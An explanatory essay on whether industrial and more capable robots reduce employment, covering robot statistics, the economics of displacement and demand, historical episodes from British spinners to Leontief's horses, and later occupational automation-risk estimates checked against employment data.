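# Will more capable robots displace workers? The long-run concern and the evidence so far

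## How a robot can cost jobs, add jobs or move them

Robots weld car bodies, paint panels, pack boxes and carry goods across warehouses, all work that people have been paid to do. Economists have argued for generations over whether such machines leave people with fewer or worse jobs, a prospect that John Maynard Keynes called "technological unemployment". Two claims now dominate the argument. The first is that robots already in use have reduced the work available to people in manual and routine jobs. The second is a forecast that more capable robots, able to learn tasks instead of following a fixed program, will do the same on a much larger scale.

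Data on employment and wages can test the claim about present robots. The forecast also needs a reason to think that the effects of a welding arm in a car plant are a guide to the effects of a machine that can move from one kind of work to another. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in a review of occupations that writers on automation often name as vulnerable, reports that many observers see the newer systems as a break with the hand-coded, rule-based programs of the past. The bureau points out that this view implies little reason for heightened alarm if new robots merely succeed older technology as the source of productivity growth and employment trends continue. The forecast therefore depends on the newer machines having effects that older technology did not.

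### What counts as a robot

Most research on robots and jobs relies on one set of figures, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) collects each year from nearly all the world's suppliers of industrial robots. In *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the federation defines an industrial robot as a manipulator, typically a jointed arm, that runs under automatic control and moves along at least three axes. Users can reprogram its motions without altering the hardware, and they can adapt it to a different application with some physical changes.

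That leaves out much labour-saving machinery. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, give textile looms, lifts, cranes and conveyor belts as examples of machines that do not qualify, because they serve a single purpose, cannot take on other tasks or need a human operator. The federation also excludes automated storage and retrieval systems, equipment built only to load a machine tool, and arms that a person steers remotely. The wheeled robots that move goods around warehouses usually have no arm, so the federation classes them as service robots. When a firm mounts an arm on one, Müller explains, the federation counts the arm in its industrial statistics and the wheeled platform in its service statistics. A study that uses the industrial statistics therefore covers mostly factory arms and misses much of the change in warehouses.

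Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was 9 per cent more than a year earlier and more than double the total seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 robots during the year, including 354,000 in China and almost 38,500 in the United States, which came second. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029.

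The installation figures are more reliable than the figure for the stock. Outside Japan, the federation estimates the stock by adding up the last twelve years of installations, assuming that every robot stays in use for exactly twelve years. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the true average might be closer to fifteen years, while Müller expects some recent cheap models to last less than five.

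Five million robots are still thinly spread. The world average is 152 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). South Korea has 1,066 per 10,000, Singapore 873 and Germany 469.

The forecast about more capable machines mainly concerns general-purpose robots, which are built to do many different physical tasks without being re-engineered for each one. The best known are humanoids, which have a roughly human shape and move on legs or wheels. According to the federation's figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), buyers took about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, compared with almost 250,000 professional service robots of all types. Factories installed more than eighty industrial robots for each humanoid sold. The federation adds that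 most humanoids in use do specialised work and often need a person to operate them remotely, so they have had little chance so far to affect employment statistics in either direction.

### Tasks and the three forces

Robots take over tasks, and most jobs contain several. A machine operator may load parts, watch for faults, clear jams and train new workers. If a robot loads the parts, the employer can give the operator more of the remaining work or run the line with fewer operators.

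Until recently, the tasks most open to machines were routine ones, whose rules someone could write down as instructions. Placing the same weld at the same point on every car body is routine and clearing a cluttered table is not, even though welding well takes training and almost anyone can clear a table. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recounts how economists used this distinction to explain why technology seemed to threaten middle-skilled jobs more than low-skilled service jobs. The middle-skilled jobs contained more work that programmers could codify, whereas service jobs relied on sensory perception, common sense and other tacit skills, which people use without being able to spell out the rules. A robot that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write the rules, so the forecast extends beyond routine work.

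An occupation's title is a poor guide to its exposure to automation. Some estimates of the jobs at risk from self-driving trucks use a broad category of three million drivers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only 1.7 million of these drive heavy trucks. Some of those, such as cement truck drivers, do not work the long motorway routes best suited to automation.

A robot's effect on the demand for labour depends on three forces. The first is displacement, the loss of work to a machine that now does the task. It can mean a layoff, a lower wage or a hire that the employer never makes. Displacement often attracts little notice, because firms may dismiss nobody and instead not replace people who leave.

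The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. When a robot lowers the cost of making a product, the price falls, and customers buy more of it or spend the money they save on other things. Either way, their spending creates demand for workers to do the tasks that machines have not taken over, in the same industry or another. The size of this effect depends on how much money the robot saves, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's formal model of tasks. A robot that costs nearly as much as the workers it replaces displaces as many of them as a cheaper one would, but it barely lowers the price and so creates hardly any new demand.

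The third force is the creation of new kinds of work for people. Robots create some of this work directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about two-thirds of a robot's cost goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it. But much of the new work has no direct link to robots, and it may not go to the people who lost the old work. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, expects intelligent robotics to cut employment in some occupations and create tasks in others, and says the outcome depends on factors such as social protection and collective bargaining.

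Theory alone does not settle whether automation's displacement effect or its productivity effect is stronger. According to Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo hold that automation always produces both, and that displacement has been stronger with industrial robots. This finding covers particular machines in a particular period, and the balance has been different for other technologies.

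### Why work is not a fixed quantity

The amount of work in an economy changes with prices, incomes, population and what people have learned to want. Economists call the belief that it is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy. If it were fixed, every hour a robot worked would be an hour a person did not, and robots would have to cause unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics observes that machines have reduced the number of jobs in some occupations while the workforce has moved into others, often new ones. In its projections, the Bureau assumes that a growing population usually raises the total demand for labour even while output per worker is rising.

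The bureau applies the same reasoning within occupations. When a machine takes over part of a job, the employer may fill the freed hours with other duties, some of them new, and keep the same number of people. Estimating job losses by counting automated tasks assumes that the work within each job is fixed.

This argument is about total employment, and individual workers can be worse off even if the total does not fall. Suppose a town loses 100 assembly jobs and a city 300 miles away gains 100 jobs in care homes. The total is unchanged, but the assemblers may be unable to move, may lack the training or may have to accept lower pay, and the new jobs may come years after the old ones went. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds little sign of a general acceleration in job loss, but adds that its results do not minimise the hardship of workers who lose their jobs.

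Exposing the fallacy removes one bad argument that total employment will fall, but it does not prove that employment will hold up. People have stayed employed as the total amount of work grew because there was always some work they could do better or more cheaply than a machine. The forecast about more capable robots is that this will no longer be true.

### When a lower price saves the jobs

Suppose a firm employs 100 people, and their wages make up half of its costs. It installs a robot that cuts the labour needed for each unit by 20 per cent. Ignoring the cost of the robot, this reduces the firm's cost per unit by 10 per cent. If the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, the price also falls by 10 per cent.

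How much more the customers then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Employment, as a multiple of its old level, is roughly

0.8 × (1 + 0.1 × elasticity of demand).

The factor of 0.8 is the displacement effect, since each unit now needs a fifth less labour. The term in brackets is the part of the productivity effect that arises within this market.

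| Elasticity of demand | Rise in sales | Workers needed, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 84 |
| 2.5 | 25% | 100 |
| 4 | 40% | 112 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, customers want little more of the product however cheap it becomes, and 16 jobs go. At 2.5 the extra sales exactly offset the saving in labour. At 4 the firm needs 12 more people than before, even though each unit takes less work. (The formula is an approximation. If the elasticity were the same at every price, the break-even point would be about 2.1.)

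These assumptions make it easier for the robot to add jobs. If the robot's cost takes up half the saving, the price falls by only 5 per cent and the break-even elasticity doubles to 5. If wages are a fifth of costs instead of half, the price falls by 4 per cent and the break-even elasticity is 6.25. A firm that keeps the saving as profit sells no more than before and needs 80 people, whatever the elasticity. The owners may spend that profit and create work elsewhere.

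The elasticity of demand can also change over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of warehouses. Partial automation may lower retail prices and expand online shopping, so that total warehouse employment grows even though each warehouse needs fewer workers. Once online shopping stops growing, further automation reduces employment. Jobs could therefore still decline after a long period in which robots and jobs increased together.

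Acemoglu and Restrepo think an industry that automates is more likely to lose workers than gain them, relative to other industries. In their model, such an industry's share of jobs falls unless customers switch very readily from other industries' products to its own. They describe the condition for a loss as "easily satisfied for plausible parameter values", which is a judgement about what values are realistic. Because the result concerns an industry's share of jobs, it does not show whether total employment falls.

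### Four places to look for the effect

Researchers measure the effect of robots on workers, firms, local areas and whole economies. The same robot can produce a gain in one of these and a loss in another.

A study of workers follows people who held jobs when the robots arrived. It will record a loss for an assembler who moves to worse-paid work, even if the plant has since hired more technicians than it lost assemblers. It will record no loss if the plant keeps everyone and stops hiring. It misses the harm from avoided hiring, the jobs that a growing firm would have created without automation, because the people who would have filled those jobs were never on the payroll and so are not in the sample.

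A study of firms compares those that buy robots with those that do not. Demand for one firm's product can be more elastic than demand for the whole industry's, because the firm can take customers from its rivals. Suppose that ten equal firms each employ 100 people to make 100 units, and that one of them installs the robot from the example. Its customers compare prices closely, so its elasticity is 4. It now sells 140 units and employs 112 people. Total demand for the industry's product grows by only 10 units, so the other 30 units come from the nine rivals, which need 30 fewer workers. The firm with the robot has added 12 jobs, but the industry as a whole has lost 18. In French manufacturing, Brown reports, firms that added robots became more productive and profitable, while greater use of robots reduced employment across the industry.

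A study of local areas captures the effect on nearby rival firms and on the shops and builders that lose trade when factory workers have less to spend. It leaves out most of the benefit of lower prices, because customers for a car or a washing machine live all over the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimate that each robot reduces employment by about six workers within a US commuting zone (a group of counties where most residents both live and work), but by 3.3 in the country as a whole.

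Most people want to know how robots affect employment nationally, which is the hardest effect to measure. Comparing areas with many robots to areas with few shows only the difference between them. If cheaper goods raised employment by the same amount everywhere, the comparison would miss that gain. Researchers have to add it back using a model of how areas trade with one another and share the profits from robots, so their national estimate depends on how accurate that model is. If the shared gain were large enough, the areas with the most robots could fall behind the rest even as national employment rose.

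## Alarms about machines before 2000, and what followed

Britain had no unemployment figures when the first great alarm about machines began in the 1770s. Spinning wool, cotton and flax by hand was probably the largest source of work outside farming. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that it employed about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the population, nearly all of them women. Workers smashed some of the new spinning machines, and in 1780 a pamphleteer proposed taxing the machines.

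Schneider used more than 200 written sources, including an official survey of parishes in 1834, to find out what became of the spinners. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. The new spinning factories had not made up for the lost work. In 1851 they employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. The survey does not isolate the effect of the machines from the other changes of those sixty years, although several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning unprompted. Some spinners surely found other work, but nobody knows how many.

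### Ricardo's machine

David Ricardo, the leading English economist of his day, had long believed that machines did workers no lasting harm. He reasoned that if stocking-makers lost their jobs, the capital that had employed them would employ them to make something else. He changed his mind in a chapter called "On Machinery", published in 1821, a decade after textile workers known as Luddites began wrecking knitting machines in Nottingham. The chapter was new to the third edition of his *Principles*, as Freni and Salvadori note in *Ricardo on machinery* (2019).

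In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year, half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce necessaries worth £7,500. The capitalist consumes £2,000 as usual, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages.

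| | Before | Year of building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In Ricardo's example, the owner of a new machine has the same capital and profit as before, but the machine has absorbed money that used to pay wages, so the owner can employ only 42 of every 100 former workers at the old wage. With the machine's help, those 42 produce enough to cover their own wages, repairs and the profit, so the owner has no reason to restore the old level of output. Ricardo concluded that workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

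He then qualified this conclusion. His example assumed that a machine appeared suddenly and that its owner bought it with money that would have gone to wages. In practice, he thought, machines spread gradually, and firms bought them mostly with new savings. Cheaper goods would also let owners save more and eventually hire more workers. He argued that if a country discouraged machinery, capital would move abroad and no longer employ anyone at home.

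Ricardo's arithmetic therefore shows that a machine can reduce the demand for labour, but not when one will. His qualifications describe the following century better than his example does. Real wages and the number of jobs have risen fairly steadily across the industrialised world since the mid-nineteenth century, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses* (2015).

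### The shoemakers

Total employment can rise while one trade suffers permanent harm. In 1860 the United States had more than 130,000 shoemakers, about 2 per cent of all workers. The McKay stitcher, which factories first used in 1861, let a less skilled worker sew on soles 60 times as fast as a craftsman. Gordon McKay, who owned the patent, licensed it so selectively that in 1870 about 700 machines were in use in just 15 counties. Shoemakers elsewhere faced more competition where railways could deliver factory shoes to their customers more cheaply.

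In *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, Cockriel (2024) used those differences to measure the damage. He followed individuals from one census to the next and compared shoemakers with people in other occupations, in counties with more and less exposure to the machine. Within ten years, shoemakers in the most exposed tenth of counties were 23 percentage points more likely to have left the trade than those in the least exposed tenth. They were also more likely to end up in low-skilled work, and few avoided these effects by moving. Among those with enough property for the census to record, the most exposed had 16 per cent less, a gap worth 1.3 years of a shoemaker's wages.

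Shoemakers' children lost too. The share who were in the trade ten years later fell from 29 per cent before the machine to 15 per cent afterwards. In the exposed counties they went into lower-paid occupations, and the difference persisted in 1900. Cockriel infers losses of up to 2.2 years' wages for a shoemaker and 2.5 years' for a child from how readily people abandoned the craft. These estimates depend on a model of how people choose occupations, whereas the property gap comes straight from the census.

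Most of this does not show in the industry's totals. Employment in shoemaking fell from 123,000 in 1860 to 87,000 in 1870, then recovered to 115,000 by 1880, and average pay rose throughout. But the new jobs went largely to people other than the displaced craftsmen. Entrants to the industry came from poorer and less literate families after the machine arrived, so it gave an opening to workers below the craftsmen it had ruined.

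Bootmaking also shrank in England, but with less harm to established workers. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of English bootmakers, which found that 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs emerged between 1851 and 1911. Established bootmakers rarely lost their jobs, and the craft declined because young men stopped entering it.

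### Keynes and the automation scare of the 1960s

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes blamed technological unemployment on people discovering ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He considered it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", and his essay is mostly an argument against pessimism. But he also forecast that within his own lifetime, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they had taken until then.

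Mass unemployment did follow in the 1930s, but most economists blame the collapse in spending during the Great Depression. Keynes also expected people to take much of the gain from machines as leisure, and for a time they did. The average working week in US manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but then the decline stopped. The normal week was still 41.8 hours in 1977, according to the economist Wassily Leontief's *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (1979).

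The first industrial robot started work at General Motors in 1961. It came from Unimation, the first company to make industrial robots, and ran for 100,000 hours before the Smithsonian Institution put it on display, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). One robot could hardly have caused that year's alarm about automation, which came during the United States' second recession in three years. The writer Walter Buckingham predicted that 160,000 unemployed people in Detroit would probably never return to making cars, partly because automation had taken their jobs. But Hunt and Hunt (1983) point out in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* that employment in the car industry reached new peaks in the middle of the decade.

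The most famous warning of the 1960s was *The Triple Revolution* (1964), an open letter to President Lyndon Johnson from the Ad Hoc Committee, a group of scientists and social theorists. It argued that computers combined with automatic machinery would give the economy almost unlimited capacity to produce while needing less and less human labour. The White House replied that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject. The resulting National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress attributed unemployment mainly to a sluggish economy in its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted the report's emphasis on public spending and tax policy as ways to keep demand high enough for full employment.

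US unemployment averaged 3.5 per cent in 1969, which is strong evidence that automation had not made people out of work in 1961 unemployable. It is weaker evidence about the letter's long-run claim, because the machines of the 1960s could do only a narrow range of tasks and the Vietnam War was adding to demand.

### Forecasts of the robot population in 1990

Alarm returned with the recession of the early 1980s, this time about robots. Pat Choate expected 10 to 15 million American manufacturing workers, and a similar number in services, to lose their existing jobs as robots spread through the economy and production moved abroad, with much of the job loss coming before 1990. Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole made an equally extravagant prediction in the other direction, of up to 1.5 million jobs for robot technicians by 1990.

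For *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (1981), Ayres and Miller, engineers at Carnegie-Mellon University, asked firms that used robots which jobs the machines could do. Sixteen firms replied. From their answers, Ayres and Miller estimated that the robots then on sale could in theory replace about 1 million of the 8 million factory operators in the United States, and that robots with rudimentary sight or touch could replace 3 million. They thought this would take at least twenty years, and considered it "conceivable" that robots would replace almost all operators by 2025. That date has passed, and American factories still employ millions of production workers.

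Hunt and Hunt, economists at the W. E. Upjohn Institute in Michigan, first estimated how many robots each industry would buy and then how many jobs those robots would eliminate. This approach ruled out claims that robots would displace millions of workers or need 1.5 million technicians, because even the most optimistic industry experts expected no more than 150,000 robots by 1990.

Hunt and Hunt estimated that the US had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 and forecast 50,000 to 100,000 by 1990. Assuming each robot replaced two workers, they calculated that robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs and create 32,000 to 64,000 in making, installing and maintaining the machines. They expected few layoffs, because enough people left factory jobs each year to absorb most of the cuts. They expected the harm to fall mainly on young and less educated people whom factories would no longer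 hire.

Even this forecast was too high. In September 1991 the Associated Press reported 37,000 robots in the United States, slightly fewer than American factories installed in 2025 alone. The trade association's estimate reached 53,000 only around the end of 1994, according to WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995), so the country reached the low end of the forecast range about four years late. At two jobs per robot, 37,000 robots would have eliminated about 74,000 jobs, but nobody counted the actual losses.

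Hunt and Hunt expected the number of robots to grow by 30 to 40 per cent a year, though their own calculations for earlier technologies might have led them to a lower figure. The number of computers in the United States had grown by about 25 per cent a year in the 1960s and 1970s. The number of machine tools that ran on programmed instructions, which observers in the early 1960s had expected to threaten machinists' jobs, had grown by only 15 per cent a year. The actual growth rate for robots to 1991 was a little over 20 per cent a year.

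Technical limits explain only part of the delay. Even when a robot can do a job, employers may not find it worth buying for years. Japan had 176,000 robots by 1991, and a US Commerce Department analyst told the Associated Press that robots had caught on faster there and in Germany because labour was scarcer and more expensive.

### Leontief's horses

Ricardo had imagined a farmer who sacks fifty men and feeds horses the food the men would have eaten. Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, reversed the comparison and asked what happened to the horses. He developed the comparison most fully in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints.

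Leontief argued that earlier machines had been good for workers because engines replaced muscle, but people still had to guide them. Guiding complicated machinery took more and more mental skill, and wages rose as employers competed for that skill. He argued that computers and robots were now replacing the mental work as well, and that in principle any worker who follows specific instructions could lose the task to a machine.

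High productivity does not protect workers from being replaced. On a farm that is changing from horses to tractors, the harvest per horse rises every year because the harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls. Leontief observes that, by the usual measure, the horses become more productive as they become less worth keeping. The farmer cares about the total cost of each method.

Lower pay cannot save a job for long either. Feeding horses less might have delayed their replacement by tractors, but tractors kept improving and horses have to eat. Wages also have a floor. Workers who lose one job may have no other to move to, just as most horses that lost their work in transport and farming had no other productive use.

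The history of horses makes the argument harder to dismiss. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of horses and mules in the United States increased sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. By 1960 only three million were left.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, explains why the railway did so little damage to horse employment. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one within about three years of 1830. But the railway also created work for horses, carrying passengers and goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled in the second half of the nineteenth century. The internal combustion engine could do this new work too, although even in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

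Leontief did not say when the human equivalent would happen, so his forecast is hard to prove wrong, but the near-term evidence went against him. US unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 but has generally been far lower since, and the essay on horses adds that median real wages have not fallen as he feared.

### Which replies survive better machines

The standard reply to alarms about machines is that displaced workers move to new tasks. History supports this reply better than any other, but it fails if machines can do the new tasks just as well at lower cost.

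Some economists answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad relative to the machine. The essay on horses gives an example. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough five acres or move 50 ton-miles, so the horse is relatively better at ploughing. If a farmer has three acres to plough each day, giving one of them to the horse frees the tractor to move 10 more ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse. A worker can therefore have a comparative advantage in a task that doesn't pay enough to live on.

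Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that consumers' seemingly unlimited wants do not guarantee jobs for people, since demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century without preserving work for horses. They make an exception for services in which the customer wants a person, such as teaching, live theatre, sport or a friendly bar. Machines cannot take that work by becoming more capable, just as engines did not end horse racing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede that there might not be enough of this work for everyone.

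Property would still provide income under full automation, since the profits from robots have to go to somebody, but it would help only people who own enough of it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of a society generally owns little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. People could also still vote to spread the income more widely. Alaska already pays most residents a yearly share of its oil revenue, which came to $1,884 each in 2014. Leontief wrote that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote, and he wanted them to vote for shorter hours and income support. Property and votes can protect people's incomes without preserving demand for their labour.

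The record before 2000 is strong evidence against predictions that a new machine will cause mass unemployment within a few years. The forecasters of 1961 and the early 1980s mistook the effects of a recession for the effects of machines, expected firms to buy robots much faster than they did, or both. The record is much weaker evidence against Leontief's comparison of workers to horses, because no machine of that period could also take over whatever work displaced workers moved into. The number of horses had grown for sixty years by 1900, but machines still replaced them later.

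## Forecasts of jobs at risk since 2013, checked against employment

Leontief argued in 1983 that a machine could take over any task a worker does by following specific instructions. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tested a similar idea on American data in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, whether clerical work or manual work such as moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. They also expected computers to make people more useful in tasks such as solving problems and managing others.

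To test this, they combined official ratings of what each occupation requires with census and survey data on who held which job. They then ranked the economy's use of each kind of task on a scale where the 1960 average is 50.

| Kind of task | 1960 | 1980 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | 50 | 55 | 49 |
| Routine clerical and other mental work | 50 | 53 | 44 |
| Non-routine manual | 50 | 44 | 41 |
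| Non-routine analysis | 50 | 55 | 59 |
| Non-routine dealing with people | 50 | 55 | 62 |

Routine work, both manual and cognitive, grew until about 1980 and then shrank. In the 1990s, routine manual work fell most in the industries that had adopted computers fastest, which was not the case in the 1960s. Non-routine manual work declined more than any other kind, but computers are unlikely to be the cause. Most of the decline came before 1980, and in the 1960s it came mainly from employment moving between industries.

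Some manual work was thought safe from automation because it relies on tacit skill. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". A driver cannot write down how she judges whether a cyclist is about to turn, and people cannot explain most of how they see, grasp objects and move about in untidy places. Autor and colleagues listed cleaning and truck driving as jobs where computers had little scope either to replace people or to help them.

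They made one exception for employers who can control the surroundings, since a machine then needs less flexibility. A robot that can't find a bracket on a cluttered bench can still weld it if a clamp holds every bracket in the same position.

### From seventy occupations to 47 per cent

Ten years later, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) argued that the boundary had moved. Computers were now using large data sets to drive through city traffic and read handwriting, both of which the 2003 paper had given as examples of non-routine tasks. Frey and Osborne concluded that, with enough data, machines could take over almost any task outside three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence.

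Perception and manipulation matter most for manual work. Robots in 2013 handled irregular objects badly and often could not recover after dropping something. Frey and Osborne thought engineers were unlikely to solve these problems fully within a decade or two, but they expected employers to get round some of them by simplifying the work. Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots that Amazon bought in 2012, had solved navigation by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. Builders could make parts of a house in a factory, where robots would not have to cope with mud and weather.

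To estimate how many jobs were at risk, Frey and Osborne held a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the official task descriptions of 70 occupations. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They picked only occupations they felt sure about. For example, dishwashers and taxi drivers got a 1, while waiters and housekeeping cleaners got a 0.

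Next they described every occupation by nine characteristics from O\*NET, a database of job requirements developed for the US Department of Labor. Three cover the physical bottleneck: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces or awkward positions. Originality and knowledge of fine arts represent creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others represent social intelligence. Most of the scores measure the level of ability a job requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges quickly a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery a high level.

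A statistical classifier then estimated how the nine characteristics relate to the 70 labels. It calculates a value *f* for each occupation, which is higher the more the occupation resembles those labelled 1, and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and an *f* of about 0.85 gives 0.7. In the simplest version of the model, each characteristic adds a fixed amount to *f* or subtracts a fixed amount from it. Frey and Osborne preferred a more flexible version, called a Gaussian process, in which the effect of one characteristic can depend on the others.

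They tested the classifier by fitting it to half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, over a hundred random splits. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, the flexible version scored 0.89 and the simple one 0.83. The scores are good evidence that the experts labelled occupations consistently, but no evidence that the labels were correct, since nobody in 2013 could observe which occupations machines would eventually be able to take over.

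Frey and Osborne accepted that some of the workshop's labels might be wrong, and kept the classifier's result where it differed from a label. Waiters, whom the workshop had judged safe, received a 0.94 probability of automation, while delivery drivers, whom it had judged replaceable, received 0.69.

Finally, Frey and Osborne calculated a probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations for which they had data, which together held 138 million jobs. They called anything above 0.7 high risk and anything below 0.3 low risk. The high-risk occupations employed 47 per cent of American workers, the medium-risk ones 19 per cent and the low-risk ones 33 per cent. Because of the cut-off, the high-risk total includes everyone in an occupation just above 0.7 but no housekeeping cleaners, whose occupation scored 0.69.

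Many jobs in untidy surroundings scored well above the high-risk threshold, including those of roofers (0.90), landscapers (0.95) and restaurant cooks (0.96). These scores are odd if perception and manipulation were expected to stay difficult for machines. The averages for each risk group help to explain them. High-risk occupations needed slightly more manual dexterity than medium-risk ones (36 against 34) and far more than low-risk ones (22). Low-risk occupations stood out for originality (51, against 32 for the high-risk group) and social skills. Needing manual dexterity therefore did almost nothing to lower a job's risk score, and the 47 per cent estimate is least convincing for jobs that could be automated only with robots.

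### What the number meant and what could refute it

Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if it was "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They stressed that they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually take. Their calculation leaves out wages, the price of the machines, regulation, public resistance and new jobs. But they also described the probabilities as a rough timeline and expected a first wave of automation to replace most workers in transport and logistics, so readers had some reason to take the 47 per cent figure as a forecast of job losses.

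Employers may not automate a job even when a machine can do it. If a robot could do everything a cleaner does but cost $60 an hour to run, cleaners would keep their jobs. Even when employers do buy the machines, employment in the occupation can rise if demand for its product is elastic enough. Frey and Osborne's estimate is therefore compatible with employment growing in a high-risk occupation or shrinking in a low-risk one.

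A record of machines failing at the work could refute the estimate. If the probabilities are right, there should eventually be equipment that can do every task in at least 70 per cent of the high-risk occupations. In 2033, two decades after the forecast, an investigator could sample these occupations and look for machines, at any price, that do the whole job in ordinary workplaces without human help. Finding them for only a third of the sample would refute the estimate, whatever had happened to employment. Finding them just as often among the low-risk occupations would also refute it, because the nine characteristics would then have failed to distinguish the two groups.

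Because the estimate covers an "unspecified number of years", its defenders can always ask for more time. A claim about adoption is easier to test because it has to specify a date and a number of machines. Hunt and Hunt's robot forecast for 1990 could therefore be checked against the actual count, and it was wrong.

### Why counting tasks gave 9 per cent

Other researchers soon applied the American probabilities to European workforces, and estimated that as many as 59 per cent of jobs in Germany were at high risk. The method assumes that everyone with the same job title does the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, built on Frey and Osborne's approach but dropped that assumption. They used an international survey of adult skills in which workers reported what they did in their jobs. They estimated that an average of 9 per cent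 of jobs across 21 countries were at high risk, including 6 per cent in South Korea, 9 per cent in the United States and 12 per cent in Austria.

Suppose 100 machine operators belong to an occupation with a 0.9 probability of automation. Counting by occupation puts all 100 at high risk. If a survey finds that 80 of them also train colleagues or deal with customers, which machines do badly, their individual probabilities might fall below the high-risk threshold of 0.7. The number at high risk would then drop from 100 to 20, even though the assumptions about what machines can do have not changed.

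Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) made a similar estimate for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and arrived at 14 per cent. They too allowed for differences between jobs within an occupation, as Hyee explains in *Technological change and the labour market*. According to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), the 14 per cent are jobs with at least a 70 per cent chance of automation, and a further 32 per cent of jobs were less exposed. The share at high risk ranged from 6.5 per cent in Norway to 34.6 per cent in Slovakia.

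| Estimate | What it scores | United States | Average across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations | 47% | not estimated |
| Arntz and colleagues | Individual workers' tasks | 9% | 9% (21 countries) |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Individual workers' tasks | 10% | 14% (32 countries) |

The two task-based figures for the United States are nearly the same, so much of the gap between the averages may come from the additional countries.

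The lower figures can miss displacement that happens when employers rearrange tasks, so it would be a mistake to treat them as better forecasts of job losses. They count a job only if its own probability of automation is high. But if a machine takes over 60 per cent of the work of ten operators, the employer can divide the rest among four of them, and the other six lose their jobs even though none of the ten jobs was fully automatable.

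Arntz and colleagues argued against treating even the 9 per cent figure as a forecast of job losses, because new machines spread slowly, law or cost can rule them out, and workers can switch to other tasks. They cited evidence that workers adjusted to earlier computers mostly by changing tasks within their occupations. Much of the gap between the 47 and 9 per cent estimates comes from how researchers count jobs, and hardly any from disagreement about what robots can do.

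### High-risk jobs grew, but more slowly

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, compared the risk scores behind the 14 per cent estimate, which describe jobs as they were in 2012, with employment growth in 21 countries up to 2019. Across 38 occupations, employment grew by 6 per cent in the riskier half and by 18 per cent in the safer half. Total employment grew in every country, and growth was no weaker in countries with more jobs at risk.

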